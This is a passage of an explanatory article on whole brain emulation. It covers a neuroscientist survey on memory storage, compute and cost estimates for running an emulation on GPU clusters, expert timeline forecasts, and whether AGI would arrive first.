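A preserved brain may also contain too little information for emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. Yet the median respondent gave only about a 40% chance that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough, even in theory, for a successful emulation. When asked what else might be needed to read out a memory, respondents most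 often chose measurements of the brain's changing activity. If they are right, cheaper scanning won't be enough, and emulation will depend on recordings of brain activity, which are the hardest to make.

### Running the emulation on a large cluster

Suppose that running a human brain takes 1e18 FLOP/s, the 2008 roadmap's figure for a spiking network. The general-purpose circuits of an H100, a common AI chip, perform about 6.7e13 FLOP/s, so the emulation needs about 15,000 chips. That is about 15% of xAI's Colossus, which has 100,000 graphics processors. (Companies have since built larger clusters.) Colossus has a peak of about 1e20 FLOP/s, 100 times what the emulation needs, but most of that peak comes from tensor cores, circuits designed to multiply dense grids of numbers. The LessWrong memo says that a simulation of scattered spikes can't use them. Storing the state of every synapse takes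 10,000 to 40,000 chips by the memo's estimate, or 10% to 40% of a cluster the size of Colossus.

Now suppose that the figure is 2e21 FLOP/s, from the seven-layer network fitted to a simulated neuron. This is 20 times the peak of Colossus. However, a convolutional network consists mostly of dense multiplications, so it can use tensor cores, and about two million chips would be enough at peak speed. The 2,000-fold gap in FLOP/s thus shrinks to a 50- to 200-fold gap in chips. (This assumes that neurons of the same type can share a network. If each of 100 billion neurons had its own 9.2 million weights, storing them at two bytes each would take about 23 million chips.)

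The memo quotes a forecast that the world's stock of chips will grow from the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 to 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. Two million chips would be 5% of the 2026 total. If the largest clusters grow at the same rate, about 2.4-fold a year, one will reach 20 times the size of Colossus in three and a half years. Nobody expects a scan of a human brain that soon, so choosing between 1e18 and 2e21 FLOP/s makes little difference to the date of a first emulation.

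The choice makes much more difference to the price. At the memo's rate of $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour and two million cost $4 million. Researchers would have to run the emulation many times while they corrected it. If those tests added up to a year of brain activity at normal speed, they would cost about $350 million with 20,000 chips and $35 billion with two million, which is more than Schons's rough budget for some of the earlier steps.

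Computing power could still delay emulation if an emulation has to model the brain's chemistry in full detail. The roadmap estimates that a model tracking chemical concentrations everywhere in the brain would need 1e25 FLOP/s, which is 100,000 times the peak of Colossus. Even at 2.4-fold annual growth, which chipmakers may not sustain, clusters would take more than 13 years to reach that speed.

### Forecasts for a human emulation

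Schons considers it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades. He calls this timeline optimistic, and it assumes that an emulation of a small brain succeeds first. He expects the first convincing mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion and the first human one tens of billions, though he says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The human budget is hard to reconcile with his estimate of $100 billion for the first human connectome, unless scanning becomes much cheaper.

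The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed were far more cautious. Sandberg's forecast falls between the two, with a median of 2064 for the necessary technology, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*

| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | Fly or fish larva, 2029 to 2034 | 2030s, or ten years later | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
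| Sandberg, median | | | 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, median response | Worm, about 2045 | About 2065 | About 2125 |

Even the latest date in Schons's range is earlier than the survey's median for humans. Part of the gap may be because Schons has in mind a generic brain built from many people's data, without any one person's memories, while the survey was about whether memories survive in the brain's structure. The samples also differ. Schons drew on conversations with people who mostly work on the technology, and fewer than one in ten of the neuroscientists invited to the survey replied, so neither group necessarily represents the field.

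Earlier optimism about brain simulation is a reason to forecast cautiously. In 2012 the neuroscientist Henry Markram wrote that his team had begun building a complete simulation of the human brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project started the following year with about €1 billion to spend over a decade. It took on related goals from Blue Brain, an earlier effort to simulate a rodent brain. Schons acknowledges that several of the original aims proved harder to reach than expected.

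### Whether AI arrives first

The LessWrong memo forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It forecasts human brain emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest if AGI doesn't help. On those dates AGI comes first, and the memo finds almost no overlap between serious forecasts of the two. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so more money could narrow the gap, but the field would need years to hire and train enough people to spend it.

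AI is already speeding up parts of the work. Software traced the fly's neurons before people corrected the tracings, and Princeton University (2025) reports that methods developed while mapping a piece of mouse cortex have become much faster over several years. AI tools also help with fitting, since newer simulation programs let researchers set a brain model's parameters by gradient descent.

Automation can't remove the physical steps, though. In Wellcome's plan for the mouse, imaging would still take five years even if proofreading were free and instant, unless someone bought more microscopes. Schons doubts that AI will dramatically speed up the whole process, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue and can go only as fast as the chemistry allows.

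The memo estimates how fast the process could go if AGI already existed. Learning the rules would take 3 to 12 months, because neurons grown in a dish need 1 to 3 months to mature before each round of experiments. Scanning, emulating and checking a mouse would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a person 2 to 4 more. These steps have to happen largely one after another, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The author thinks six months might be possible if everything worked the first time and someone spent about $10 billion on equipment, but considers more than a year more realistic.

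This calculation is rough, and the author relied heavily on the AI model Claude to make it. Its weakest part is the time allowed for learning the rules. If a hundred million measurements proved too few, or the mouse forgot things it should remember, the team would have to repeat the slowest steps. Still, the memo and Schons agree about which steps AI can't easily speed up. They differ mainly in how much equipment and money they assume will be available.

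An emulation that arrived after AGI would have to compete with it. If the emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run and thought at one to five times human speed, each hour of human-equivalent thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. This assumes the emulation runs on 20,000 chips. If it needed two million, the cost would be 100 times higher. The memo's author concludes that emulations would be useful only where someone specifically wanted a human mind, and that they would most plausibly matter during the transition to advanced AI if AI development were halted worldwide.

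Work on emulation might even make AI arrive sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers who had solved only part of the problem could use what they had learned about the brain to build more capable AI, making it more likely that AI arrives before emulation. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would speed up AI by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent advances in AI. That estimate is an average based largely on past contributions, so it is a weaker guide to the case the critics fear most, in which AI progress stalls and the missing idea comes from studying the brain.
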